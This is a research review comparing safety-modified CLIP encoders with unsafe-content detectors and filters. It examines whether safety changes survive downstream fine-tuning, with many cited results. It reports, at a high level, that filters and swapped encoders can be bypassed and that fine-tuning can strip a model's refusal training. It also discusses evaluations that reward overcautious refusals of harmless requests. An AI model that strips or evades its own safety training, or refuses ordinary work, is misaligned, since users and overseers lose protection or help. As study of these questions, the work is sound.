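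Systems with several encoders need a fix for each one. DES was much less effective in Stable Diffusion XL, where its version for the second encoder covers only sexual content. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because DES also did worse on sexual prompts:

| Generator | Prompts | Original encoders | DES | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | sexual | 24.1% | 1.0% | 96% |
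| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | hate | 40.5% | 6.2% | 85% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | sexual | 17.1% | 6.6% | 61% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | hate | 41.0% | 19.9% | 51% |

Training each encoder separately may leave gaps that appear only when the generator combines them. But separate training can work, since ShieldCLIP used it too and did much better than DES. In generators that also use T5-XXL, the unsafe part of a prompt could still get through that third encoder even if both CLIP encoders were fixed.

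### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI both used a classifier to remove adult content from the generator's training images and replaced OpenAI's text encoder with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, which was trained on LAION's public web data. The new encoder produces token vectors of 1,024 numbers instead of 768, so users could not switch back to the old encoder without other changes.

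Users soon complained that the new version produced poor images of people and responded poorly to artists' names. Two weeks later, Stability AI released version 2.1 and explained that the filter had removed many pictures of people from the training data. It had trained the model further with a less strict filter and kept the new text encoder, so any improvement in images of people came from the data or the extra training. It is harder to tell what caused the trouble with artists' names, because the old and new encoders were trained on different captions, which may have named different artists.

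The effect on safety is just as hard to attribute. Hu and colleagues found far fewer nude body parts in images from version 2.1 than from version 1.4. But when Poppi and colleagues checked images generated from I2P prompts with NudeNet and Q16, they flagged 36.9% for version 2.0, compared with 35.7% for version 1.4. They then replaced only version 2.0's text encoder with its Safe-CLIP version, and the rate fell to 17.2%. This drop must come from the encoder because the generator and its training data stayed the same, whereas both changed between versions.

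## Who needs an encoder that still recognises unsafe content?

Some systems have to recognise unsafe content. Moderators use them to search uploaded pictures for violence, and investigators use them to search archives for evidence of crimes. Medical software has to tell a wound from healthy skin, and an app that describes photographs to blind people should mention a gun if there is one. Redirection trains an encoder to give unsafe pictures the embeddings of harmless ones, which removes information that these systems rely on.

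In Poppi and colleagues' search tests, ShieldCLIP ranked a harmless picture first for almost every unsafe caption from ViSUv2. This protects someone browsing a photo library, but it would hinder a moderator using the same captions to find violent uploads.

### Safe descriptions that are wrong

In an example from the ShieldCLIP paper, Poppi and colleagues gave LLaVA a real photograph of a bathroom sink. With the original CLIP encoder, LLaVA described a red liquid that appeared to be blood and suggested that an injured person was trying to clean up. With Safe-CLIP, it described dirty, murky water with a spoon and a toothbrush floating in it. With ShieldCLIP, it described a red and white sink filled with water.

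Both new descriptions count as safe in the captioning test, but both are wrong about the liquid, and the second attributes the colour to the sink. Other captions described a sex toy as a banana or a hot dog, and added a man to a scene where the original model had described only a woman. Poppi and colleagues present these captions as successes that drop the explicit content and keep the general context, but they did not measure how often the captions were accurate.

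Such errors follow from how this research defines safety. D'Incà and colleagues call a model safe if the text it rates most similar to each image is safe, even when the image is not. Blood is on their list of unsafe categories, so an accurate caption for the sink would count as unsafe. To meet the definition, a model has to score an incomplete or false caption above the accurate one.

A wrong description can itself be dangerous. If the encoder no longer recognises blood, a blind person who photographs a sink to find out whether they are bleeding would hear that the water is dirty. A refusal would be more useful, because they would at least know to ask someone else.

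The effect on medical images is harder to predict. If the image classifiers flagged a picture of surgery, ShieldCLIP's training would pull it towards its harmless caption, which would preserve the medical meaning, but also towards an unrelated everyday photograph. Poppi and colleagues did not test the encoder on medical images.

### Detectors that depend on CLIP

Many detectors of unsafe images use CLIP because it learned what such images look like from its web training data. One is Q16, which Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) developed in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* to help people find disturbing content in their datasets. They started with two sentences, one describing an image as about something positive and the other as about something negative. They froze both of CLIP's encoders and adjusted only the two sentence embeddings until the embeddings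 separated pictures that people had rated as morally bad from pictures rated as good.

Q16 classified 96.3% of the rated pictures correctly, and about 60 training pictures were enough to exceed 90%. ResNet50, a standard image network, reached at most 85.0% when trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the same task. A ResNet50 from CLIP reached 90.6%, so CLIP's training probably accounts for much of the advantage.

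Schramowski and colleagues also ran Q16 on OpenImages, a public collection of labelled photographs, and it flagged 43,395 of 1.74 million images. One of these showed American soldiers posing with dead bodies at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Human annotators had already checked this image, and its labels were "person", "man", "clothing" and "human face". An investigator searching an archive for such an image would also need an encoder that recognises unsafe content.

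ShieldCLIP itself depends on an encoder that recognises unsafe content, since Q16 and NudeNet determined which pictures its training would redirect.

LAION, the organisation behind several large public image collections, trained a classifier that takes an embedding from CLIP ViT-L/14 and returns a score from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). LAION reported 96.1% accuracy on 3,000 hand-labelled images, according to *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023). NVIDIA's data-cleaning software uses this classifier and requires embeddings from the same CLIP model, according to the documentation for its *NSFW Classifier*. An earlier LAION classifier did not take CLIP embeddings as input. However, its developers used CLIP to find training images close to keywords such as "porn" (*LAION-5B*, 2022), and a safety-tuned encoder would probably have found the wrong images.

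Stable Diffusion's safety checker also uses CLIP. It compares the embedding of each finished image with the text embeddings of 17 unsafe concepts and flags the image if its embedding is too close to any of them.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Defense Against Toxic Images via Inherent Multimodal Alignment in LVLMs*, built a detector for chatbots and called it SafeCLIP. Despite the name, it works in the opposite way to Safe-CLIP, because it relies on what the original encoder knows about unsafe images. LLaVA's image encoder computes a summary vector that LLaVA normally discards. The detector compares this vector with five short descriptions for each of eight categories: neutral, pornography, blood, guns, insulting gestures, knives, alcohol and cigarettes. If $s_{c,k}$ is the cosine similarity to description $k$ of category $c$, the probability of that category is

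$$p(c)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{e^{100\,s_{c,k}}}{\sum_{c'}e^{100\,s_{c',k}}}$$

If any category other than neutral exceeds 0.6, the program adds an instruction to the user's question, telling LLaVA to refuse if the image is harmful.

With the detector, LLaVA-1.5 avoided describing the unsafe content in 66.9% of cases, up from about 1% without it, while the system wrongly treated 3.2% of neutral images as unsafe. When Zhao and colleagues added the instruction to every question instead, LLaVA refused 84.9% of unsafe images but also 86.7% of neutral ones. The ability to tell unsafe images from neutral ones therefore came from the encoder. The detector added only 7.2% to the response time for neutral images, because the encoder had already computed the vector. A separate check with the moderation model LlavaGuard added 500%.

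The approach still has weaknesses. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardAlign*, report that defences of this kind remain inaccurate in complex scenes.

### What happens to a detector when the encoder changes?

A detector that receives only an embedding can't distinguish two images with the same embedding. If redirection worked perfectly, the picture of the gun and the photograph of the cake would have identical vectors. Such a detector would have to label both safe or both unsafe, and would be wrong about one.

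Redirection is imperfect in practice, so some difference usually remains, but an existing detector may no longer respond to it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the photograph of the sink has a similarity of 0.24 to a description of blood and 0.20 to a neutral description. Ignoring the other categories, Zhao and colleagues' formula gives blood a probability of 98%. If a safety change moved the similarities to 0.21 and 0.22, the probability would fall to 27% and the detector would miss the picture. A developer might be able to detect it again by lowering the threshold or training a new classifier on the changed embeddings.

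Neither the ShieldCLIP paper nor the HySAC paper runs existing detectors or newly trained linear classifiers on embeddings from Safe-CLIP or ShieldCLIP, and there may be no published test that does. The HySAC paper offers indirect evidence. When searching only unsafe images, the original CLIP ranked the right one first for 73.1% of unsafe captions, and Safe-CLIP for 58.0%. Safe-CLIP can therefore still tell many unsafe images apart, which suggests that a retrained detector might work. However, it may be matching the harmless parts of each scene, such as a sofa or a street. ShieldCLIP redirects unsafe inputs more strongly, so it may leave less for a detector to use.

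### How often detectors flag harmless content

Keeping the unsafe signal has costs too, because detectors make mistakes. Poppi and colleagues compared several detectors with HySAC, which keeps unsafe content in a separate region of its embedding space. They used one set of nude images and one mixed set of 205 unsafe and 237 harmless images:

| Detector | Nude images missed | Unsafe images missed, mixed set | Harmless images flagged, mixed set |
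|---|---|---|---|
| LAION classifier | 2.7% | 11.0% | 0.1% |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 13.6% | 22.1% | 2.0% |
| Q16 | 71.5% | 29.4% | 8.3% |
| NudeNet | 8.8% | 24.6% | 4.5% |
| HySAC | 0.5% | 6.8% | 16.5% |

The paper gives HySAC the highest accuracy on the mixed set, at 78.9%, compared with 76.9% for the LAION classifier. These figures don't match the error rates, which imply an accuracy of about 88% for HySAC and 95% for the LAION classifier. A simple classifier on top of an unchanged CLIP may therefore be the better detector, at least at these thresholds.

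The low false-alarm rates are probably too optimistic, because the harmless images contained no people. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) found that three common classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. The classifiers also made more mistakes on younger people and people with lighter skin. The HySAC paper took its settings for the LAION classifier and the Stable Diffusion checker from this audit, so those two were probably among the three tested.

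Art causes similar problems. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested three classifiers on artistic nudes in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* and found that errors depended on gender and artistic style. They attribute some of the difficulty to relying on the picture alone, and propose a classifier that also uses text. Such a classifier needs an encoder that can represent nudity and its context together.

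Accuracy also varies by subject. *UnsafeBench* (2024) measured F1, which penalises missed images and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. Q16 scored 0.69 on violence but 0.14 in the health category. In ImageNet, Q16 flagged hundreds of pictures of gas masks, ticks and spiders. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise people to review the flagged images instead of deleting them automatically.

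Some tests count overcautious behaviour as success. Zhao and colleagues' evaluation classifies any description that mentions a knife or alcohol as harmful, so a model improves its score by refusing to describe someone cooking dinner with a knife.

False alarms matter most when unsafe images are rare. LAION's earlier classifier caught 96.45% of unsafe images and wrongly flagged 7.96% of safe ones. If 30 of every 1,000 images in a collection were unsafe, the classifier would flag about 29 of them and about 77 safe images.

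Safety training can make the same kinds of mistake. ShieldCLIP's harmful concepts, which come from an earlier dataset called CoPro, include "LGBTQ+ individuals". Poppi and colleagues grouped this concept with transphobia and homophobia in a category they named "discrimination". A language model wrote the unsafe captions from these concepts, so some may simply describe LGBTQ people. ShieldCLIP's separate labels protect such captions only if the labelling model labels them safe. The researchers did not test the effect on LGBTQ content, but they acknowledge that their definition of harm could marginalise some communities.

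These mistakes are harder to notice in an encoder than in a detector. If a detector blocks a photograph of a gay couple, the platform can notify the uploader, who can then appeal. If the encoder redirects the photograph, it may just stop appearing in search results.

### Should unsafe concepts be removed or kept separate?

The best argument for removal is that a detector protects people only while it is running. D'Incà and colleagues point out that filters leave the underlying model unsafe and that users can bypass them. Someone who runs an open image generator on their own computer can switch the filter off, but has no equivalent switch to restore an unsafe concept that the encoder no longer represents.

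An encoder that clearly separates unsafe content can also help people find it, as HySAC's search results showed. Poppi and colleagues respond that any vision-language model can be misused. They plan to release HySAC without the step that moves queries outward, but this offers little protection because their paper describes the calculation and a programmer with the model could add it back.

They argue that unlearning hides a model's flaws, whereas a model that still recognises unsafe content lets its operators detect biases and gaps in training. It also lets them set different rules for different laws, cultures and organisations. A museum and a children's search engine could use the same encoder, with the museum showing nude paintings and the search engine blocking them. Unlearning would take this choice away from both, and neither could fully reverse it if the information were gone.

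Which argument is stronger depends mainly on what the encoder is for. An image generator rarely needs its text encoder to represent pornography or gore, so removing that ability does little harm, although some prompt filters rely on the same encoder. Latent Guard, for example, checks for forbidden concepts in a representation built on top of it. Removal is harder to justify for the image encoder in a chatbot, a moderation tool or an archive, because these systems have to report what is in a picture. An operator can use the safety-tuned encoder for the main task and keep the original for detection, but this means encoding every image twice.

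## Does the safety survive when downstream developers train further?

Some developers swap in a changed encoder without retraining anything, but many others train further. Some of these keep the encoder frozen and train a new component on its output, such as a classifier for a shop's product photographs or a projector for a chatbot. Others fine-tune the encoder itself, for instance on medical scans or captions in another language.

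Freezing the encoder preserves its safety changes but does not protect the whole system. If safety training removed information from the embeddings, no later component can recover it from them. But a new component can learn to use any unsafe information that remains, including traces that the old component did not use. Fine-tuning the encoder leaves even its safety changes unprotected. The developer's loss usually has no term for unsafe inputs, so nothing keeps the embedding of a redirected caption near its safe target while the shared weights change.

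A new component can also learn unsafe content from its own training data. Suppose redirection worked perfectly and gave the gun caption the same embedding as the cake caption. A developer then trains a new image generator on the frozen encoder, using equal numbers of gun and cake pictures, each with its matching caption. The generator receives the same embedding for both captions, so it learns to draw a gun for about half of the requests for cake.

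### Why no encoding guarantees fairness for every later task

The theory of what a shared encoding can guarantee comes from research on fairness. Researchers wanted a "fair representation", an encoding of people's data that would make any classifier built on it treat two groups equally. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proved that no useful encoding can do this for all tasks.

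Their simplest result concerns demographic parity, which requires a classifier $h$ to approve the same share of groups $A$ and $D$. The unfairness is the gap

$$\big|P(h=1\mid A)-P(h=1\mid D)\big|$$

An encoding can guarantee demographic parity in every population only by making everyone look identical. Suppose a bank's classifier approves applicants with a steady income. At one branch, half of the applicants in each group have one, so the gap in approval rates is 0. At another branch, 90% of group $A$ and 10% of group $D$ have one, so the gap is 0.8, although neither the encoding nor the classifier has changed. A gap can appear with any classifier that doesn't give everyone the same answer, because some members of one group will get a different answer from some members of the other. In a population of only those people, the gap is 1.

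A second result holds even when the population stays the same. It uses equalised odds, which requires a classifier to make each kind of error equally often in both groups. Take four people from each group and two tasks, predicting who will repay a loan and who will finish a degree:

| Group | Would repay | Would finish a degree |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| $D$ | 5, 6 | 5 |

Person 4 in group $A$ and persons 7 and 8 in group $D$ would neither earn a degree nor repay a loan. If the encoding allows a perfect classifier for degrees, a lender can use that classifier to decide on loans. The lender would then wrongly approve person 3 in group $A$ and wrongly reject person 6 in group $D$, so the errors would favour group $A$. Lechner and colleagues prove that an encoding that allows perfect accuracy on two different tasks cannot rule out such unfair uses unless both groups have equal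 success rates on both tasks.

In these proofs, a representation counts as fair only if every classifier that could be built on it is fair, including a malicious one. The first result also assumes that the designer doesn't know the later population. If the designer knows it, demographic parity is achievable. *Fair Representation* (2021) shows that a suitable encoding can approximately guarantee several measures of fairness for unknown tasks, and guarantee them exactly where the measures don't conflict.

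### How hidden information can reappear

Many debiasing methods have a more modest aim, which is to stop simple classifiers from reading a concept such as gender off the embedding. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, asked what this implies for classifiers that developers train later for other purposes. For an embedding $X$, a hidden attribute $Z$ and a family of classifiers $\mathcal{V}$, they measure

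$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Z)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z\mid X)$$

The first term is the lowest average loss a classifier in the family can reach without using the embedding, and the second is the lowest average loss it can reach using the embedding. If the difference is below a small number $\varepsilon$, the embedding is "guarded" against that family. "Log-linear" classifiers include logistic regression and its multiclass version, the softmax classifier.

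Ravfogel and colleagues prove that guarding works when the later classifier gives yes-or-no answers, at least for a simplified family of classifiers with only two levels of confidence. If the embedding is guarded against that family, the answers also reveal less than $\varepsilon$ about the attribute. With more than two classes, the guarantee fails. Consider an invented collection with equal numbers of four kinds of picture, whose embeddings have two numbers:

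| Scene | Embedding | Content |
|---|---|---|
| kitchen | (1, 1) | unsafe |
| street | (−1, 1) | safe |
| beach | (−1, −1) | unsafe |
| office | (1, −1) | safe |

A logistic regression trained to detect unsafe pictures reaches its lowest loss by ignoring the embedding and giving every picture a 50% chance of being unsafe. Each number is positive just as often for safe pictures as for unsafe ones. But a classifier that labels the scene can give "kitchen" the score $5(x+y)$, "street" $5(-x+y)$, "beach" $5(-x-y)$ and "office" $5(x-y)$. For a kitchen picture the scores are 10, 0, −10 and 0, and the softmax function turns them into a probability of more than 99.9% for "kitchen". The label then reveals that the picture is unsafe. (A yes-or-no classifier for kitchens would also reveal part of this, because the example is guarded against ordinary logistic regression but not against the family in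 the theorem.)

Two encoders could produce the same effect together. If one supplied the first number and the other the second, only the combination would reveal which pictures were unsafe. Lechner and colleagues prove a similar result for fairness, showing that adding a fair feature to a fair set of features can allow complete unfairness. In principle, the safety problem could arise in generators with several text encoders, even if developers had made each encoder safe separately.

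Ravfogel and colleagues also tested the leak on real text. They encoded short biographies with BERT, a language encoder, and removed gender with a method called RLACE. Logistic regressions then predicted gender at most 2% better than always guessing the more common gender. Classifiers trained to tell two professions apart leaked little about gender across 15 pairs. But when the researchers searched for the labels that revealed gender most, classifiers with four to eight classes recovered almost all the information about it. Those labels were chosen to leak and didn't describe professions, so an ordinary classifier may leak much less.

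### Which results apply to unsafe content

Demographic parity compares groups, so it can change when the population changes, but the safety of a picture doesn't depend on what other pictures people request. A system that produced nothing unsafe for any input would stay safe for every mix of inputs. The first impossibility result therefore doesn't rule out a safe encoder.

Real systems produce some unsafe output, however, and their average rate depends on the mix of prompts they receive. ShieldCLIP's harmful-output rate for the hate prompts in I2P, for example, was higher than its overall rate, so an application that receives many such prompts will probably have a higher rate than the overall one.

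Developers who change a shared encoder for safety don't know all the tasks it will later be used for. An encoder that lets a moderation tool distinguish a gun from a cake also gives a generator the information it needs to draw the gun on request. No safety change can keep that information for one frozen component and withhold it from another that receives the same embedding.

Guardedness can be applied to unsafe content as easily as to gender, but the changed encoders aren't guaranteed to have it. Redirection is meant to produce something stronger, identical embeddings, but does so only approximately. Generators and chatbots are also far more flexible than logistic regression, so they may be able to use traces that it would miss. A leak isn't always harmful, though. A debiased hiring tool should not use gender at all, but a moderation tool needs information about whether content is unsafe.

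### Does debiasing a language model survive fine-tuning?

The oldest experiments on this question study social bias in language models. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa, a language encoder, on one task while penalising bias. They then replaced the classifier on top with a new one and fine-tuned the encoder on another dataset without the penalty.

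In the hate-speech experiments, bias meant flagging harmless sentences that mention certain groups, such as "I am a Muslim". During the first stage, the penalty made the model rely less on group names. The table shows how much false-alarm rates differed between groups on a large set of template sentences. Smaller differences are better. GHC and Stormfront are two hate-speech datasets.

| First dataset → second dataset | No first stage | First stage without debiasing | First stage with debiasing | Debiasing on the second dataset |
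|---|---|---|---|---|
| half of GHC → other half | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront → GHC | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| GHC → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Debiasing carried over clearly between two halves of the same dataset. Between different datasets, most of the improvement came from the extra hate-speech training, which helped even without debiasing. The remaining differences, 1.8 and 1.4 points, are similar to or smaller than the variation between runs. However, on a separate set of harmless newspaper sentences, debiasing raised accuracy from 66.7% to 75.3% for GHC and from 77.0% to 81.2% for Stormfront. Debiasing directly on the second dataset worked best in all three rows.

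Jin and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with freezing the debiased encoder and training only the new classifier, and found that freezing didn't always make the finished system safer. It lowered the bias score for GHC from 12.2 to 7.8 but raised it for Stormfront from 6.9 to 8.2. In a third experiment, on toxic language, it lowered accuracy on harmless tweets in African American English from 81.2% to 64.8%. The researchers suggest that a classifier on a frozen encoder is more limited and so relies on crude patterns.

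Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found that much less carried over. They also used RoBERTa, fine-tuning it to predict people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies and to detect toxic comments among almost 130,000 from Wikipedia. Before fine-tuning, they removed bias from the word embeddings with the SentDebias algorithm, added random noise, or replaced the trained weights with random ones.

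SentDebias reduced the bias in RoBERTa itself, but not in the fine-tuned classifier. Whatever the strength of the treatment, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a biography with "he" as from one with "she". A regression analysis linked the remaining bias mainly to the fine-tuning data:

| Task | Change before fine-tuning | Associated change in the classifier | Change in the fine-tuning data | Associated change in the classifier |
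|---|---|---|---|---|
| occupations | 0.3 less bias in the model's preference for "she" or "he" | 0.5% rise in the accuracy ratio of "she" to "he" biographies | 10% more "she" biographies in an occupation | 6.5% rise in the same ratio |
| toxic comments | 0.1 more negative sentiment towards a group | 3.7% more false alarms | 10% more toxic mentions of the group | 6.3% more false alarms |

Simple corrections to the data didn't work either. Balancing the pronouns within each occupation left the bias almost unchanged. Removing every mention of a group from the toxicity data helped only when the model started from random weights, which suggests that the pretrained model had already learned to associate some groups with toxic language.

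The two studies are compatible, as Steed and colleagues point out, because both show that training can overwrite bias in the original model. But they removed bias in different ways. SentDebias subtracts a few directions from the word embeddings, while Jin and colleagues retrained the whole encoder on a task similar to the later one. Redirection also retrains many layers, so it may survive better than SentDebias did. Carry-over may also be stronger when nobody updates the weights. For models that developers adapt only by changing the prompt, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* reports results that conflict with the earlier finding of little transfer.

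### What happens when a chatbot is trained on a frozen CLIP?

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, ran a similar test on CLIP. They chose ten CLIP models, out of 29, that had similar accuracy but different levels of social bias. They connected each to the same language model, Phi-3, and trained only the projector, first on 558,000 captioned images and then on questions and instructions. They then compared bias in the original encoders with bias in the finished systems' captions and answers.

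None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06). With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Earlier work that Ramos and colleagues cite did find that CLIP's biases carry over in zero-shot tasks.

The researchers attribute the difference to convergence. Because the language model is frozen, every projector has to produce vectors in the same format. To test this explanation, they compared how each system arranged the same set of images. The average similarity between systems rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 after it.

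If this also holds for safety, training a new projector could remove much of what Safe-CLIP achieves in a chatbot. The published captioning tests swapped the encoder without retraining, so they don't show whether it would. However, convergence can't restore information the encoder has lost, and a high average similarity could hide large differences on the few images that matter for safety. Developers could find out by training LLaVA's projector from scratch on Safe-CLIP and repeating the captioning test.

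Ramos and colleagues also found that a model's overall bias was a poor guide to its bias on particular subjects. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on pictures with guitars. Similarly, an encoder with a good average safety score could still be unsafe on a developer's own images.

### When the language model loses its own safety

A chatbot's language model usually has its own safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* that learning to process images can undo this training. They studied the language model's safety and did not change the image encoder to make it safer.

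Training LLaMA-2 Chat 7B on LLaVA's image data raised its rate of harmful answers to harmful text requests from 10.4% to 54.4%, even after every example that a text or image classifier flagged as unsafe had been removed. The rate reached 96.2% on harmful requests that included images. The model's general language ability barely changed. Its refusal rate on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, fell from 68.0% to 19.6%.

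Adding safety examples helped, but the result depended on when the researchers added them:

| Training | Harmful answers, text | Harmful answers, images | Refusals of harmless questions | Accuracy on image questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| image data only | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3% |
| image and safety data together | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1% |
| image data, then safety data | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3% |

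Almost all of the lost accuracy in the last row comes from one of the three tests, MME, where the score fell from 61.2 to 2.0. The other two scores fell by 5.2 and 2.8 points. The model may have scored close to zero on MME because it refused to answer or answered in the wrong format.

The best compromise came from averaging the weights of two models. One was the safest model in the table, and the other had received extra training on conversations about images:

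$$\theta=0.4\,\theta_{\text{safe}}+0.6\,\theta_{\text{chat}}$$

The merged model gave harmful answers about 0.5% of the time and scored 61.7% on image questions. Freezing layers 6 to 14, which earlier research had linked to refusals, helped much less, reducing the average rate of harmful answers from about 75% to 66%.

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes evidence that further training on harmless text can also weaken a language model's safety, and that the choice of examples matters. In one study it cites, training on harmless examples that the model represented similarly to harmful ones reduced safety.

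### Tests on image generators and the gap for CLIP

The closest evidence for encoders comes from image generators. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) took versions of Stable Diffusion v1.5 modified by 11 safety methods, fine-tuned them on harmless pictures and captions from COCO, and tested them again with unsafe prompts. The table shows robustness scores for five of the methods. A higher score means more of the safety survived. Cross-attention layers are the parts of the U-Net that take the text encoder's vectors as input.

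| Method | Part it changes | All weights fine-tuned | Only cross-attention layers | LoRA in the U-Net and text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | U-Net | 0.980 | 0.942 | 0.980 |
| UCE | U-Net | 0.942 | 0.786 | 0.819 |
| MACE | U-Net | 0.657 | 0.670 | 0.670 |
| STEREO | U-Net | 0.383 | 0.549 | 0.923 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 0.159 | 0.120 | 0.087 |

AdvUnlearn was among the least robust methods in every column. The middle column shows the results of fine-tuning the cross-attention layers, which leaves the text encoder unchanged. If Alam and colleagues used the standard version of AdvUnlearn, the system became less safe even though its safer encoder stayed frozen. AdvUnlearn trains its encoder against one U-Net, so changing how that U-Net uses the encoder's vectors could weaken the effect. Redirection may be less affected by such changes because it moves unsafe prompts to embeddings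 that already have a harmless meaning.

The type of harmless data also affected the scores. After full fine-tuning on Arabic captions, AdvUnlearn scored 0.054 and RECE scored 0.605, compared with 0.159 and 0.980 on the general data. Ordinary quality checks showed no problem after full fine-tuning on the general data. Image quality, measured by FID, improved for all 11 methods, and CLIPScore did not fall for any of them.

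The size of the damage is unclear, because the robustness scores don't match the formula in the paper:

$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta h}}$$

Here $\Delta h$ is the increase in the harmfulness score after fine-tuning. The formula gives 0.5 when nothing changes. Another method, SalUn, started with a harmfulness score of only 0.2 out of 100. Even a fall to zero would make the formula give at most 0.55, but the paper reports 1.000 with LoRA. The reported values may still rank the methods correctly, but they can't show how many more harmful images the generators produced.

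*How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) reports counts for FLUX from a small sample. Of 43 images that annotators had labelled safe, 12 received a different label after fine-tuning. Nine others became safe, so the total fell only to 40. Some of these changes may be due to chance.

There seem to be no published tests of how Safe-CLIP, SafeR-CLIP and ShieldCLIP behave after ordinary fine-tuning. Yousaf and colleagues found that SafeR-CLIP changes the encoder's weights less than Safe-CLIP does, and these smaller changes might be easier to reverse by accident. Anyone with access to an encoder's weights could also try to undo its safety training on purpose.

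A direct test would fine-tune each encoder on several kinds of harmless data, such as product photographs and medical scans, then repeat the search and generation tests. It should include the original CLIP as a control, because fine-tuning on harmless data can itself improve safety, which could hide a loss of redirection.

Until such results exist, developers who fine-tune a safer encoder need to measure its safety again, and may want an application filter as a backstop. They could instead fine-tune the original CLIP on their own data first and make the safety change last. Safe-CLIP's losses would allow this, with a frozen copy of the developer's fine-tuned encoder as the target. However, the full ViSU data aren't public, so most developers would have to build their own set of safe and unsafe pairs.

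## Is it better to change the encoder or to filter in each application?

Instead of changing the encoder, developers can add an application filter, a separate classifier or rule that checks the inputs or outputs of one application. A photo-sharing site might check every upload, and an image generator might check each picture before showing it. The filter blocks what it flags and leaves everything else unchanged, whereas changing the encoder slightly alters the result of every request without blocking any.

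### The case for changing the encoder

Poppi and colleagues argue that a safer encoder can improve several downstream systems without changes to each one. This matters most for small projects. A hobbyist who builds a photo search on CLIP will probably never add a filter, but may well download a safer version of CLIP if it is just as easy to use. The changed encoder is the same size as the original, so running it takes no extra computation.

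*OPSD-Erase* (2026) notes that a filter works only while it stays in place, and users of an open model can remove it. This favors changing the encoder, but the argument is weaker for CLIP because the original encoder remains public. Safe-CLIP and ShieldCLIP are drop-in replacements, so a user can put the original back just as easily. They protect people who don't want unsafe content but do little against someone determined to produce it. The argument is stronger for a new model whose developer never releases the unsafe version.

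### The case for filtering

With filters, each application can set its own rules, and users can appeal mistakes. Filters also don't affect the quality of what they let through. By contrast, *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026) found that aggressively removing concepts from image generators often made the generators worse at combining objects and attributes in neutral prompts.

Operators can also update a filter quickly, for example on the same day that a new hate symbol starts to spread. Retraining an encoder can be fast too, since DES takes only 90 seconds, but each developer who uses the old version then has to download the new one, test it, and perhaps adjust thresholds or recompute an index.

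### How accurate are current filters?

*UnsafeBench* tested Stable Diffusion's safety checker only on sexual images, where it scored an F1 of 0.785. It scored higher on real photographs (0.833) than on the AI-generated images it is meant to check (0.727).

Artistic style is one likely reason for such gaps. The researchers turned unsafe photographs into oil paintings and tested three other filters trained on real photographs. The filters failed more often as the style got stronger. They also failed more often when a picture was arranged as a grid of smaller ones.

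Newer filters are language models that can read a written rule. Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes one with 4 billion parameters. The developer supplies a picture and a rule, such as a ban on gratuitous violence, and the model answers whether the picture breaks it. If $\ell_{\text{yes}}$ and $\ell_{\text{no}}$ are the log-likelihoods of the two answers, the score is

$$p=\frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}/T}+\alpha}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}/T}+e^{\ell_{\text{no}}/T}+2\alpha}$$

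Here $T$ is a temperature, and $\alpha$ pulls the score towards one half. The developer chooses the threshold. A children's website might block every picture that scores above 0.3, while a news archive might block only those above 0.8.

Google compared ShieldGemma 2 with LlavaGuard, the moderation model that Poppi and colleagues used as an independent judge. Both models received Google's rules. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking pictures that the filter flags.

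| Rule | ShieldGemma 2, precision | ShieldGemma 2, recall | LlavaGuard, precision | LlavaGuard, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sexually explicit content | 87.6% | 89.7% | 67.2% | 98.9% |
| dangerous content | 95.6% | 91.9% | 82.3% | 89.6% |
| violence and gore | 80.3% | 90.4% | 39.8% | 100.0% |

About 32% of the pictures in the violence test broke the rule, which implies that ShieldGemma 2 wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless ones and LlavaGuard about 71%. On a selection of UnsafeBench pictures that Google had relabelled, ShieldGemma 2 wrongly flagged 4.1% for violence and 11.3% for danger, compared with 59.9% and 31.4% for LlavaGuard.

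These tests favour ShieldGemma 2, because Google wrote the rules, trained the model on them and used them to relabel the test pictures. Google's labels also mark as harmless many pictures that the UnsafeBench annotators had considered unsafe, so some of LlavaGuard's false alarms would have been correct under the original labels.

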